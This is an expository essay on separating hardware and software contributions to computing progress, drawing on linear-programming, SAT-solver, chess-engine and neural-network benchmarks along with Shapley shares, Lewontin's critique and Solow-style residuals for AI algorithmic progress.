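# Causal attribution when hardware and software improve together: contribution, causal link and feedback

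## Four questions about two technologies that improve together

Two technologies often improve over the same years. Computer hardware and software have done so for decades, as manufacturers have made chips faster and cheaper and programmers have found ways to reach the same answer in fewer steps. The term *joint improvement* covers any such case, whatever the cause. Causal attribution is the work of finding the cause. The two may have improved for separate reasons, one may have helped the other, or each may have helped the other. Forecasts depend on which of these happened. Someone who expects chip progress to slow needs to know whether software progress will slow with it. Someone who expects AI systems to help with AI research needs to know whether that help would make progress keep accelerating or only maintain its present pace.

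### A speed-up of 43 million

A much-quoted example of joint improvement appears in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report on federally funded computing research by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The example, from Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin, is a production-planning model solved by linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when every cost and limit is a straight-line function of the quantities chosen. Solving the model would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. The council credited faster processors with a factor of about 1,000 in this roughly 43-million-fold speed-up, and better algorithms with a factor of about 43,000.

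The two factors multiply, because a program that needs 43,000 times fewer steps, on a machine that does each step 1,000 times faster, finishes 43 million times sooner. Percentages of a product make little sense, so the usual move is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log₁₀(43,000,000) = log₁₀(1,000) + log₁₀(43,000)

7.63 ≈ 3.00 + 4.63

On this count, hardware supplied about 39 per cent of the improvement and algorithms about 61 per cent. Counting in doublings gives the same shares. Over the fifteen years, processor speed doubled about ten times, or once every eighteen months, while the efficiency of the algorithms doubled about fifteen times, or roughly once a year. If hardware and software each grow at a steady rate, overall speed grows at the sum of the two rates (exactly when the rates are in logarithms, approximately when they are small percentages).

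*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes what looks like the source of the 43,000. Bixby founded CPLEX, whose linear-programming software first appeared in 1988. In November 2002 he ran that first version on a planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, using a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, a modern machine at the time. The run took 29.8 days. The 2003 version took 59.1 seconds on the same type of machine, which makes it about 43,500 times faster. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives about 82 years, so somebody probably calculated the 1988 time by combining a real measurement of the software gain with a round number for the hardware gain.

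A different benchmark gives different shares. *Solving Linear Programs* (Grötschel, 2013) presents a broader set of Bixby's results for 1988 to 2004, in which algorithms contributed a factor of 3,300 and machines a factor of 1,600. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 52 per cent of the improvement and machines for 48 per cent. Linear programming is also not typical of algorithms in general. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) points out that the council based its claim that algorithms had outpaced processors on data from linear solvers, and goes on to examine 113 algorithm problems. According to the summary in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), between 30 and 43 per cent of those problems had improved at least as fast as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and around half had barely improved.

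### What the split leaves open

News coverage of the benchmark used a slippery word. insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011) repeats a passage from the New York Times in which the factor of 1,000 is "attributable to faster processor speeds". A reader could take "attributable" as a claim about how the total divides, or as a claim about what made what happen. At least four questions are in play:

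1. How much of the total improvement did each technology contribute?
2. Did progress in one technology drive progress in the other?
3. Is there a loop, so that progress in a technology comes back to help its own later progress?
4. If there is a loop, does it make progress accelerate?

The logarithms measure each technology's contribution, at least for one benchmark and one pair of dates. They do not show whether one technology drove the other. That is a question about a *causal link*, which exists if changing the progress of one technology would have changed the progress of the other. Any claim of a causal link depends on a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if one stated factor had been different and the rest had been left to respond. Here, would programmers still have found the factor of 43,000 if processors had stopped improving in 1988, and would processors still have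 become 1,000 times faster if software had stood still?

*Designing a Digital Future* gives a reason to doubt the second of these. Alongside the benchmark, the council explains that turning denser transistors into faster systems requires further invention, including new design tools for laying out circuits with hundreds of millions of parts. Those tools are software, so some of the factor of 1,000 that the split attributes to hardware may have depended on software progress, and the logarithms cannot show how much.

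A *feedback loop* is a chain of causes through which progress in a technology contributes to its own later progress. For example, today's software helps engineers design next year's chip, and that chip helps programmers write the software of the year after. The reasoning isn't circular, because each effect comes later than its cause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines feedback loops in nearly the same way, as a system's outputs today becoming its inputs tomorrow, and notes that most technologies arguably have them. Finding a loop is therefore not very surprising, and we can infer little from it alone about the future pace of progress.

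*Acceleration* means a rise in the proportional growth rate. If a technology's performance runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 over successive years, its absolute gains increase but its growth rate is constant, so it is not accelerating. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, a constant growth rate appears as a straight line and acceleration as an upward bend. The stricter term *self-sustaining acceleration* means a growth rate that keeps rising while all outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed.

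People often confuse the last two questions. Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers use "recursive self-improvement" both for a technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would describe almost any technology in history, and for one that has fully automated its own improvement. They quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. They reply that it need not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last or if some other input limits the loop. With outside inputs fixed, the growth rate of a technology that feeds back on itself can fall, stay constant or rise. Their rough calculation for AI suggests that today's loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger.

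### The possible causal structures

Cunningham and colleagues draw their models as directed graphs, with an arrow from one quantity to another when the first is an input to producing the second. We can draw hardware and software the same way.

The simplest causal diagram has no arrow between hardware and software. Chip makers and programmers each have their own ideas, budgets and methods, and the two technologies improve together by coincidence. A *common cause* adds a third item with an arrow to each. For example, growing demand for computing might fund both chip factories and programmers. Hardware and software would then improve together, and slow together if demand disappeared, without either affecting the other. This structure is the easiest to mistake for a direct link.

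A one-way causal link can run in either direction. An arrow from hardware to software might stand for programmers trying methods that older machines could not run in reasonable time. An arrow from software to hardware might stand for circuit-design tools. Together, the two arrows form a loop.

A technology can also have an arrow to itself, meaning that its past progress affects its later progress. In a standard economic model that Cunningham and colleagues start from, the efficiency that algorithms have already reached affects how quickly researchers find further improvements. Earlier discoveries may speed up later ones by serving as tools, or slow them down by using up the easy ideas.

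Real technologies probably combine several of these patterns. A common cause may drive most of the improvement in both technologies, while one also has a weak effect on the other. Feedback may also be indirect. For example, better AI systems can raise a company's revenue, which the company can spend on more computing power to build still better AI systems.

### Three worlds with the same curves

A toy example shows how little we can learn from the curves alone. Let hardware grow at rate *h* and software at rate *s*, and suppose we observe that both rates equal a constant *g*. Here are three worlds in which that would happen.

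| World | What sets hardware growth | What sets software growth | Observed growth of each | Software growth after hardware freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | *h* = *g* | *s* = *g* | *g* | *g* |
| Driven | *h* = *g* | *s* = *h* | *g* | 0 |
| Loop | *h* = *g*/2 + *s*/2 | *s* = *g*/2 + *h*/2 | *g* | *g*/2 |

In the independent world, each technology has its own sources of progress. In the driven world, software has none and grows at whatever rate hardware does. In the loop world, each technology would grow at *g*/2 on its own and also gains half of the other's growth rate, so *h* = *g*/2 + *s*/2 and *s* = *g*/2 + *h*/2. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *h* = *g*/2 + *g*/4 + *h*/4, so *h* = *g*, and by symmetry *s* = *g*.

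If hardware is now frozen, existing machines keep running but no better ones appear. With *g* at 40 per cent a year, compounded continuously, software over the next five years becomes about 7.4 times better in the independent world and 2.7 times better in the loop world, and does not improve at all in the driven world. Before the freeze, nobody could have distinguished these worlds using the recorded growth, however many years the record covered.

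The accounting split cannot distinguish these worlds either. Overall performance grows at 2*g* in every world, half from hardware and half from software, so hardware's logarithmic share is always 50 per cent. But freezing hardware removes half of overall growth in the independent world, three quarters in the loop world, and all of it in the driven world. How much hardware contributed and how much would have been lost without hardware progress are different questions, and they have the same answer only where the technologies are independent.

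The loop world has feedback but no acceleration. Without the feedback, both technologies would grow at half the rate. Suppose that the two links switch on at some date and take a year to act. With *g* at 40 per cent, growth in each technology rises from 20 per cent a year to 30, then 35, then 37.5, and approaches 40. Progress accelerates during those few years. Afterwards the growth rate is higher than it would have been without the loop, but it has stopped rising, because each trip round the loop adds only half as much growth as the one before.

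### What kind of data would tell the worlds apart

*Identification* means having data for which the rival causal explanations predict different things. All three worlds predict steady growth, so a record of it can't distinguish them, and neither could another decade of the same growth. Grötschel's benchmark has the same weakness, because hardware and software both kept improving between the two years it compares, 1988 and 2003.

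Freezing hardware distinguishes the three worlds in the table, but only because the table lists so few. In a fourth world, with a partial one-way link, hardware grows at *g* whatever software does, and software grows at *g*/2 plus half of hardware's rate. Freezing hardware there slows software to *g*/2, as in the loop world. Freezing software instead separates the two, because hardware continues at *g* under the one-way link but slows to *g*/2 in the loop. If a third factor drives both technologies, freezing hardware leaves software growing at *g*, as in the independent world, and only a change in the third factor would reveal the common cause.

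Nobody can freeze an industry, but a smaller disturbance would do if it came from outside. Suppose *g* stays at 40 per cent and an unrelated event takes 3 percentage points off hardware's own source of growth. In the loop world, hardware growth falls by 4 points, because software growth falls by 2 points and half of that fall feeds back into hardware. Under the partial one-way link, hardware growth falls by only the original 3 points and software growth by 1.5. Software loses half as much as hardware in both cases, so the loop shows only in hardware's extra point, which an observer can't identify without knowing the size of the original disturbance.

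Even a clean disturbance can mislead if its effects are delayed. Bixby's slides include a history of mixed integer programming, a harder relative of linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Theorists published useful ideas from the 1950s onwards, but commercial programs largely kept to an older approach until 1998, when a new generation of software adopted those ideas. The chart of speed-ups labels this change "Mined Theoretical Backlog". A field with such a backlog could keep improving for years after hardware stopped improving, by using ideas that had already been published. An observer who looked too soon would place the field in the independent world.

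## Running old software on new machines and new software on old ones

A *crossed experiment* separates the hardware and software gains that a comparison across years combines. The experimenter runs an old and a new program on both an old and a new machine, using the same set of problems each time. Comparing the two programs on one machine measures the software improvement, and comparing the two machines with one program measures the hardware improvement. Bixby ran both versions of CPLEX only on the modern machine, so his test was half of such an experiment.

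### How to fill the four cells

The test problems have to be easy enough for the old program on the old machine to finish some of them, and hard enough for the new program on the new machine to take a measurable time. After twenty years of improvement in both hardware and software, few problems meet both requirements. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, rejected a collection from the early 1990s because a modern program solved nearly all of its problems in under a second each. They also rejected the newest competition problems, some of which were too large to run on an old computer. They used 200 problems that earlier researchers had sampled from competitions in 2009 and 2012.

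Experimenters also have to get the old machine and the old program working. Fichte and coauthors collected old computers from friends and colleagues, but had to reject a Pentium II because it could use only 512 MB of memory. The programs were harder to get working. The source code of one seems to have disappeared after its author retired. Another survived only as an executable file that would not run on any recent version of Linux. Old operating systems were also hard to find and would have lacked drivers for the new machine, so the experimenters installed modern ones on both computers, which meant that the old hardware was tested with new system software.

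All runs need the same time and memory limits. Once all four cells are filled, they give two measurements of the hardware gain, one with each program, and two of the software gain, one on each machine. If the two measurements of a gain differ, there is an *interaction*, meaning that the gain from one improvement depends on whether the other is present.

### The Time Leap Challenge

The propositional satisfiability problem, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Fichte and colleagues set up a contest between two teams. One team ran new SAT solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and 1.5 GB of memory. The other ran old solvers on a 2019 computer with two Xeon Silver processors at up to 3 GHz and 128 GB of memory. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each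 of the 200 problems. The researchers also ran the old solvers on the old machine and the new solvers on the new one.

| Solver | Year | Problems solved, 1999 machine | Problems solved, 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | | 53 | 80 |
| *Solved by at least one old solver* | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
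| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | | 94 | 191 |
| *Solved by at least one new solver* | | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old machine, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new machine. Each group solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its solvers finished. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

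The contest compares only old software on the new machine with new software on the old one. The other two combinations show that each improvement helped more when the other was present. New hardware let the average old solver finish 27 more problems and the average new solver 97 more. New software added 41 problems on the old machine and 111 on the new one. Going from old-and-old to new-and-new added 138 problems, and about 70 of those, roughly half, required both improvements. That figure may be too low, because the new solvers on the new machine solved nearly all the problems available.

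The averages also hide wide variation between solvers. Grasp solved only three more problems on hardware twenty years newer, while siege solved 56 more. If Grasp had been the only solver on the team, hardware would have seemed to contribute almost nothing.

To isolate a single idea, the experimenters also ran solvers by Donald Knuth, who wrote programs representing several periods in a uniform style and without hardware tricks. One uses the older method, which backtracks whenever a guess fails, and another uses the method that took over around 2000, which also learns a new constraint from each failure. With Knuth's preprocessor attached, the older method solved 4 problems on the old machine and 45 on the new one, while the newer method solved 31 and 104. The newer method therefore solved 27 more problems than the older one on the old machine and 59 more on the new machine, so the interaction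 between hardware and software does not come only from solvers tuned to modern chips. Small counts are noisy, though. Without the preprocessor, the older method solved 6 problems on the old machine and only 4 on the faster one.

### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured hardware and software separately for the optimization problems behind the 43-million example. For hardware, they ran one program, CPLEX 7, on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. Over 33 linear programs, the new machine was 21 times faster on average, ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times. A second test used a part of CPLEX that had apparently not changed in twenty years, since its old and new versions took the same number of steps. This test showed a 20-fold speedup. That advantage halved when other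 programs kept the modern machine busy.

To measure the gain from software, they ran solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the modern machine and compared the fastest solver from each period on each problem. The new solvers were about 9 times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. Multiplying these by the 20-fold gain from hardware gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000 times.

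These totals assume that hardware and software gains don't interact. Koch and colleagues could not check this because the new 64-bit solvers would not run on the old 32-bit machine, which left one of the four combinations of solver and machine untested. They do give a reason to expect some interaction, in the opposite direction from the one in SAT. Most solvers for mixed-integer programs split a problem into a tree of cases, and most of the algorithmic improvements shrink the tree. Of 339 test problems, the old solvers finished two without splitting them, and the new solvers finished 25. Recent processors mainly offer more cores, which help by working on many cases at once, so a better algorithm that leaves fewer cases gains less from the newer hardware.

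The factor of 50 covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems that both generations could solve within a day. In a standard set of 240 problems, 149 remained unsolved by every old solver after 24 hours on the modern machine. Better software cut the time for these problems to an average (geometric mean) of 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues decline to turn this into a speed-up because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed.

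Other measurements of the same field give very different totals. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems on which successive releases of commercial solvers, on fixed hardware, doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a total speedup of nearly 700,000 times. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar figure of 780,000 between 1991 and 2015. Koch's factor of 50 over about twenty years amounts to one doubling every three and a half years.

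The dates explain part of the gap, because solvers improved a lot in the 1990s, but they can't explain all of it. Koch and colleagues report that Lodi (2010) compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX directly and found an average speed-up of only 67.9 times, with a time limit under which the 1991 version finished 15 per cent of the problems. The very large figures are cumulative, so they presumably multiply the gains from one release to the next. Each comparison between releases can include problems that the oldest version could never have finished, and progress was greatest on those problems.

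Hardware estimates vary as much. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* puts the hardware speed-up from 1993 to 2015 at about 570,000. It reaches a total speed-up of 450 billion by multiplying this by the software figure, not by comparing two actual runs. A hardware figure that large probably counts machines with very many processors. Someone running an actual solver would have seen a hardware speed-up much closer to Koch's figure of 20.

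### Chess engines

Chess allows a finer comparison because players and programs have Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 10 points in 11 games. An experimenter can also imitate an old computer by limiting how many positions a program may examine before each move.

hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used this method on Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. It rated about 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 home computer. The leading home-computer programs of 1997 rated about 2,500. Better software was therefore worth about 500 points on the 1997 machine, and better hardware then added about 400. These figures fill three cells. Without a rating for the 1997 program on modern hardware, nobody can tell whether the split would look the same in the other order.

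The least reliable step was converting computing speed to a calendar year. From general ratings of processor speed, hippke's first post concluded that Stockfish 8 could have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on a home computer from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used benchmarks of Stockfish itself on old processors, which moved the date to 1997. Programs of the period did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so the newer software would still have reached it roughly a decade earlier.

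The same post shows how much the value of hardware depends on the starting point. Halving Stockfish 8's search from 17.5 million positions per move lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points, while halving it from about 8,500 to 4,300 lowered the rating by 335.

hippke then tried to fill the missing cell. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the 1990s program Rebel 6 played 1,000 games against a current Stockfish on a modern machine and lost every one. A clean sweep gives no rating, only a limit on how good the loser can be. Going by their published ratings, hippke expected about one draw in 2,200 games, and so turned to a closer pair, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the newer one. Over those eight years, good home processors had become about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. In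 doublings, software supplied five and hardware three.

Hardware's share of the Elo gain depends on the rating list. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from the eightfold increase, which is half of the 379-point gap on an independent list but only 30 per cent of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing versions against each other. hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) credits computing power with a larger share, 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement across chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration.

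A further difficulty with the 32 is that the test counts Stockfish's neural network entirely as a software gain, although training the network takes a great deal of calculation before the first game begins. Stockfish has used such a network by default to judge positions since version 12. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the post that prompted hippke's later experiments, Paul Christiano (2021) asks experimenters to exclude or at least measure any knowledge that took more computing to produce than the old program's developers could have afforded. The network is a problem for tests that use Stockfish 13 but not for those that use Stockfish 8.

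### A 1989 neural network, and later AI systems

In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. It had about 1,000 artificial neurons, and its training set contained 7,291 small greyscale images. Training it on a modern computer was about 3,000 times faster, according to Siji Weekly's summary of his post, *深度神经网络*. Karpathy then modernised the training methods without changing the network's size. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this cut errors by 60 per cent.

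One gain is in speed and the other in accuracy, so they can't be added or compared. But the rerun shows that better methods could have improved the 1989 system without a bigger network. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets* (2023), a set of teaching materials based on the rerun, points out that such changes do not affect how long the finished network takes to read a digit. A 1989 machine could therefore have run the better network just as quickly, though training it would have taken longer.

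Hernandez and Brown instead measured software progress in units of computing. According to Ho and colleagues, the pair re-implemented later image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had used. Because this method holds performance fixed, it measures the software gain only at AlexNet's level, which was low by later standards.

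To study language models, Ho and colleagues fitted a curve that relates performance to model size, quantity of data and date. They evaluated 25 models themselves and collected results for the rest from about 200 papers. They estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so most of the evidence comes from old methods used with less compute and new methods used with more. They had to estimate the other two combinations from the fitted curve, whereas a crossed experiment would have measured them directly.

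### Which side each weakness favours

An old program may be unable to use a new machine's new features, so it runs too slowly there and makes the hardware gain look small. According to Koch and colleagues, faster clocks and memory help old code as it stands, new processor instructions help only after recompiling, and extra cores usually require a redesign. In their own comparison, the new solvers can use up to eight threads while the old ones mostly use one, so part of the benefit of multi-core chips is counted in the software factor. Experimenters can recompile the old program, or restrict both programs to one core, as *The future of computer chess* (2025), a forum thread, did for a match between an old engine and a current one. Restricting both to one core makes the software comparison fairer but leaves out a real hardware improvement.

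Some new software can't run on old machines. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors in 2020. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) describes a linear-programming solver written for graphics processors and tested on an NVIDIA H100, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) counts these processors among the reasons that solvers are still improving. No computer from 2001 could run a program written for them, so a crossed experiment can't divide the program's speed between hardware and software.

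The reverse problem is that nobody tuned the new program for the old machine, which makes the software gain look small there and so favours hardware. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race but was the weakest of the three new solvers on the 1999 computer, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that heavy tuning to modern hardware contributed. Similarly, the 2019 version of Lingeling, another solver they tried, solved 7 fewer problems than the 2013 version on the new machine, but 17 fewer on the old one. Likewise, hippke guesses that running Stockfish 8 unchanged on old hardware wastes a factor of a few in speed. Christiano suggests using whichever modern program works best on a very small computer, even if it is not the current champion. Fichte and colleagues are wary of going further and inviting developers to enter, because developers would optimize their modern solvers for the old machine and nobody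 would do the same for the old solvers.

Tuning solvers to the test problems biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Developers of mixed-integer solvers compete on published problem sets, and Koch and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their estimate of software progress. Default settings have probably improved too, so an old solver might gain more than a new one from expert tuning by hand.

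The choice of problems can overstate or understate the gains from software. Koch and colleagues dropped problems that the new solvers could not finish within six hours, which leaves a set that suits new software. But their average speed-up also excludes every problem the old solvers failed to finish, so it misses the largest software gains. If those failures are included, the result depends on the time limit. When a failed run counts as taking the full limit, the mixed-integer speed-up on the standard set is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Koch and colleagues therefore report the speed-up on problems that both generations solve separately from the number of problems that only the new solvers can solve. This seems the right practice, even though people like to quote a single number.

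Problem size matters even when the selection is fair. Suppose an old algorithm needs *n*² steps for a problem of size *n*, and a new one needs *n* log₂ *n*. The new algorithm needs about 100 times fewer steps at *n* = 1,000 and about 50,000 times fewer at *n* = 1,000,000. A machine 1,000 times faster therefore looks like the bigger improvement in the first case and the smaller one in the second. Real solvers behave somewhat like this. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison of linear-programming software from 1997 and 2001. The average speed-up was 2.3, but it was more than 20 on models with over 500,000 rows. In a similar test of mixed-integer solvers, the average speed-up was about 12, but it was 528 on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours.

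The 528 figure should be treated with some caution. Reordering the constraints of a mixed-integer problem can change a solver's running time enormously, so a list of the old version's slowest problems will include some that it solved slowly only by chance. The linear-programming comparison avoided this by selecting problems by size.

Christiano's design for chess uses two matches to measure how gains from software depend on the scale of the hardware. The first measures how little computing the new program needs to beat the old program running on its original hardware. The second measures how much computing the old program needs to beat the new program running on modern hardware. He gives hypothetical results of 1 per cent of the old program's computing for the first match and 10,000 times the new program's for the second. The first result would mean that software had become 100 times more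 efficient at the job the old program was built for. The second would include that gain and another factor of 100 from the new program's adaptation to bigger computers.

### What an improvement is worth and why it happened

The four cells measure how much an improvement contributes, but even with every bias corrected, they can't show why anyone made it. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a jump in the speed of mixed-integer solvers that Bixby called the mining of a theoretical backlog. One new version was almost ten times faster than the last, mainly because it introduced cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones. The finished program's gain did not depend on the faster hardware of the time, but faster machines may have led to its development by making it practical to try old ideas on hundreds of test problems.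 Or a developer may simply have decided to read the old papers. A crossed experiment would give the same result either way.

Karpathy's rerun has the same limitation. A training run that takes one minute today would have taken about two days in 1989. If researchers found the modern training methods by trying many variants, faster computers helped to produce the 60 per cent cut in errors, yet the whole cut counts as software progress in the rerun. Running a finished program on an old machine shows how it would have performed there, but not whether anyone with only old machines would have written it.

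## Dividing the credit when the improvements depend on each other

Suppose a crossed experiment produces these four scores, where the score is the amount of work done per hour.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| **Old hardware** | 1 | 2 |
| **New hardware** | 10 | 100 |

Upgrading both hardware and software raises the score 100-fold. The new hardware alone raises it 10-fold and the new software alone 2-fold, so together they would raise it 20-fold if they didn't interact. The remaining factor of 5 appears only when both are present. How much of the improvement is attributed to hardware depends on how that factor is assigned.

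### One set of scores, several splits

The logarithmic split used for the linear-programming benchmark relies on the score after the first improvement, which here depends on the order of the upgrades. If the owner upgrades the hardware first, the score goes from 1 to 10 to 100. Each step is a factor of 10, so hardware and software get 50 per cent each. If the owner upgrades the software first, the score goes from 1 to 2 to 100. The first step is worth log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30 and the whole improvement log₁₀ 100 = 2, so software gets 15 per cent and hardware 85. The shares differ, even though the machines and programs are the same, because whichever improvement comes second gets all the credit for the interaction.

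In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payment among partners who earn more together than apart. Each partner's share is the average of what that partner adds across every order in which the partners could have joined. With two improvements there are only two orders. Hardware adds 50 per cent if it comes first and 85 per cent if it comes second, so its Shapley share is the average, about 67 per cent, and software gets the other 33. Each gets what it achieves alone (50 and 15 per cent) plus half of the interaction. This equal split follows from a rule about fairness, and measuring the machines could not confirm or refute it.

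Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated Shapley shares for image classifiers in 2022. Ho and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu credited 25 to 70 per cent of the gains to algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to compute and 10 to 30 per cent to larger data sets. The ranges for algorithms and compute overlap, so either could have contributed more.

The Shapley share, which averages over the orders, still depends on the scale used. New hardware's share is 67 per cent when gains are measured in logarithms but 54 per cent when they are measured in points, because hardware adds 9 of the 99 points gained if it comes first and 98 if it comes second. In the SAT contest between old and new solvers, hardware accounts for 20 per cent of the extra problems solved if it comes first and 70 per cent if it comes second, so its Shapley share is 45 per cent.

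Another approach is to remove one improvement and measure how much of the score is lost. Lawyers apply a similar test when they ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" somebody's act. Without the new hardware, the score would be 2 instead of 100, a loss of 98 per cent. Without the new software, it would be 10, a loss of 90 per cent. The losses add up to 188 per cent because each includes the whole interaction, which disappears when either improvement is removed. Each figure correctly measures the effect of removing one improvement, but the two cannot be read as shares of one total.

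### Does a share of the credit mean anything?

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that dividing credit among causes is often meaningless when the causes interact. *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* criticized the habit of dividing a human trait into a percentage due to genes and a percentage due to environment. When two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each has laid. But Lewontin thought it absurd to compare their contributions by volume of mortar and brick when one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks.

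Lewontin also objected that a statistical split describes only one population at one time. Analysis of variance, the standard technique, measures how much of the variation in a trait goes with variation in each factor. The four scores above show the problem. If every firm in an industry has the new software and half have the new hardware, hardware accounts for all the variation in scores. In a second industry, where every firm has the new hardware and half have the new software, software accounts for all of it, even though the machines and programs work the same way in both industries.

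The philosopher Elliott Sober took up the argument in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). He separated the question of how much each cause contributed to an outcome from the question of how much difference a change in each cause would make. In physics, we can sometimes answer the first. If gravity and an electric field both pull on a particle, we can calculate the acceleration that each force would have produced alone, and the two add up to the actual acceleration. We can't divide a plant's height this way, because a plant needs both genes and an environment to grow at all. If a dose of fertiliser adds the same 10 centimetres to every variety, we know what difference the fertiliser made, but we still can't say how many centimetres the genes contributed.

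As with the plant, hardware and software score nothing without each other, so no part of the score of 100 belongs to hardware. We can only ask about the effect of a change, such as replacing the old hardware with the new. The linear-programming split assumes that this change is worth a factor of 1,000 whichever program is running, in which case the order of the upgrades doesn't matter. In the table above, however, the hardware change is worth 10 with the old software and 50 with the new.

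A practical reply to Lewontin and Sober is that a number can still be useful if we state the question first. A buyer who can afford only one upgrade should compare 10 with 2 and choose the hardware. An owner who has both and worries about losing one needs the 98 and 90 per cent figures. Two suppliers who have agreed to split a fee could use Shapley's 67 and 33. A company deciding where to spend its next dollar needs elasticities, which describe small changes from its present position. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's elasticity equals its share of spending if the company is already minimising its costs and doubling every input would double the output.

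This reply seems right, but it means that each number is useful only for the question it was calculated to answer. Much of the interest in AI's algorithmic progress comes from people who want a forecast, and a share of past progress does not give them one.

### Credit by subtraction

AI researchers rarely have all four scores. They know roughly how much training compute a model used and how well it performs, and they infer the software improvement by subtraction. The method comes from economics. In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), Robert Solow estimated how much of US growth came from more machinery and labour, and how much from better ways of using them. He couldn't measure the better ways of using them, so he weighted the growth of each input by its share of national income, subtracted the total from the growth of output, and attributed the rest to technical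 change.

Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 4 per cent with a one-third share of income, and labour by 1 per cent with a two-thirds share. The inputs account for 2 percentage points of growth, and the *residual* is the other 1. Solow's residual was about seven-eighths of the growth in output per hour worked between 1909 and 1949. The economist Moses Abramovitz had already called a similar remainder a "measure of our ignorance", because it includes everything the statistician has failed to measure.

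Cunningham and colleagues write the AI version as

C = A × T

where *C* is capability, *T* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Here *C* is in units of compute. It is the amount that the original methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. Suppose a laboratory uses 4 times as much compute as last year and gets a model that last year's methods could have matched only with 12 times as much. Then *A* has risen by a factor of 12/4 = 3. Nobody has to identify a single new algorithm to arrive at the 3.

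The equation contains no interaction between compute and algorithms. If *A* triples, the gain is the same factor for a tiny model as for the largest in the world, and it doesn't matter whether compute or algorithms improved first. Subtraction works only under this assumption, which has turned out to be the weakest part of the method.

The best-known result for language models is the halving time of eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, which amounts to a fall of nearly threefold a year in the compute needed. Their data end in 2023, so the estimate is now history, and it covers only *pre-training*, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They started from a formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

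loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from data. To represent progress, they multiplied *N* and *D* by a fixed factor for each year. A 2020 model then performs as though it were larger and trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same *N* and *D*.

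They compared about 90 versions of this formula on 231 models. Their chosen version explained about 91 per cent of the variation among models left out of the fit. Versions in which α and β could vary, so that newer methods might help large models more than small ones, explained between 88 and 91 per cent. Versions with an interaction between methods and scale therefore fitted the historical records almost as well as the version without one.

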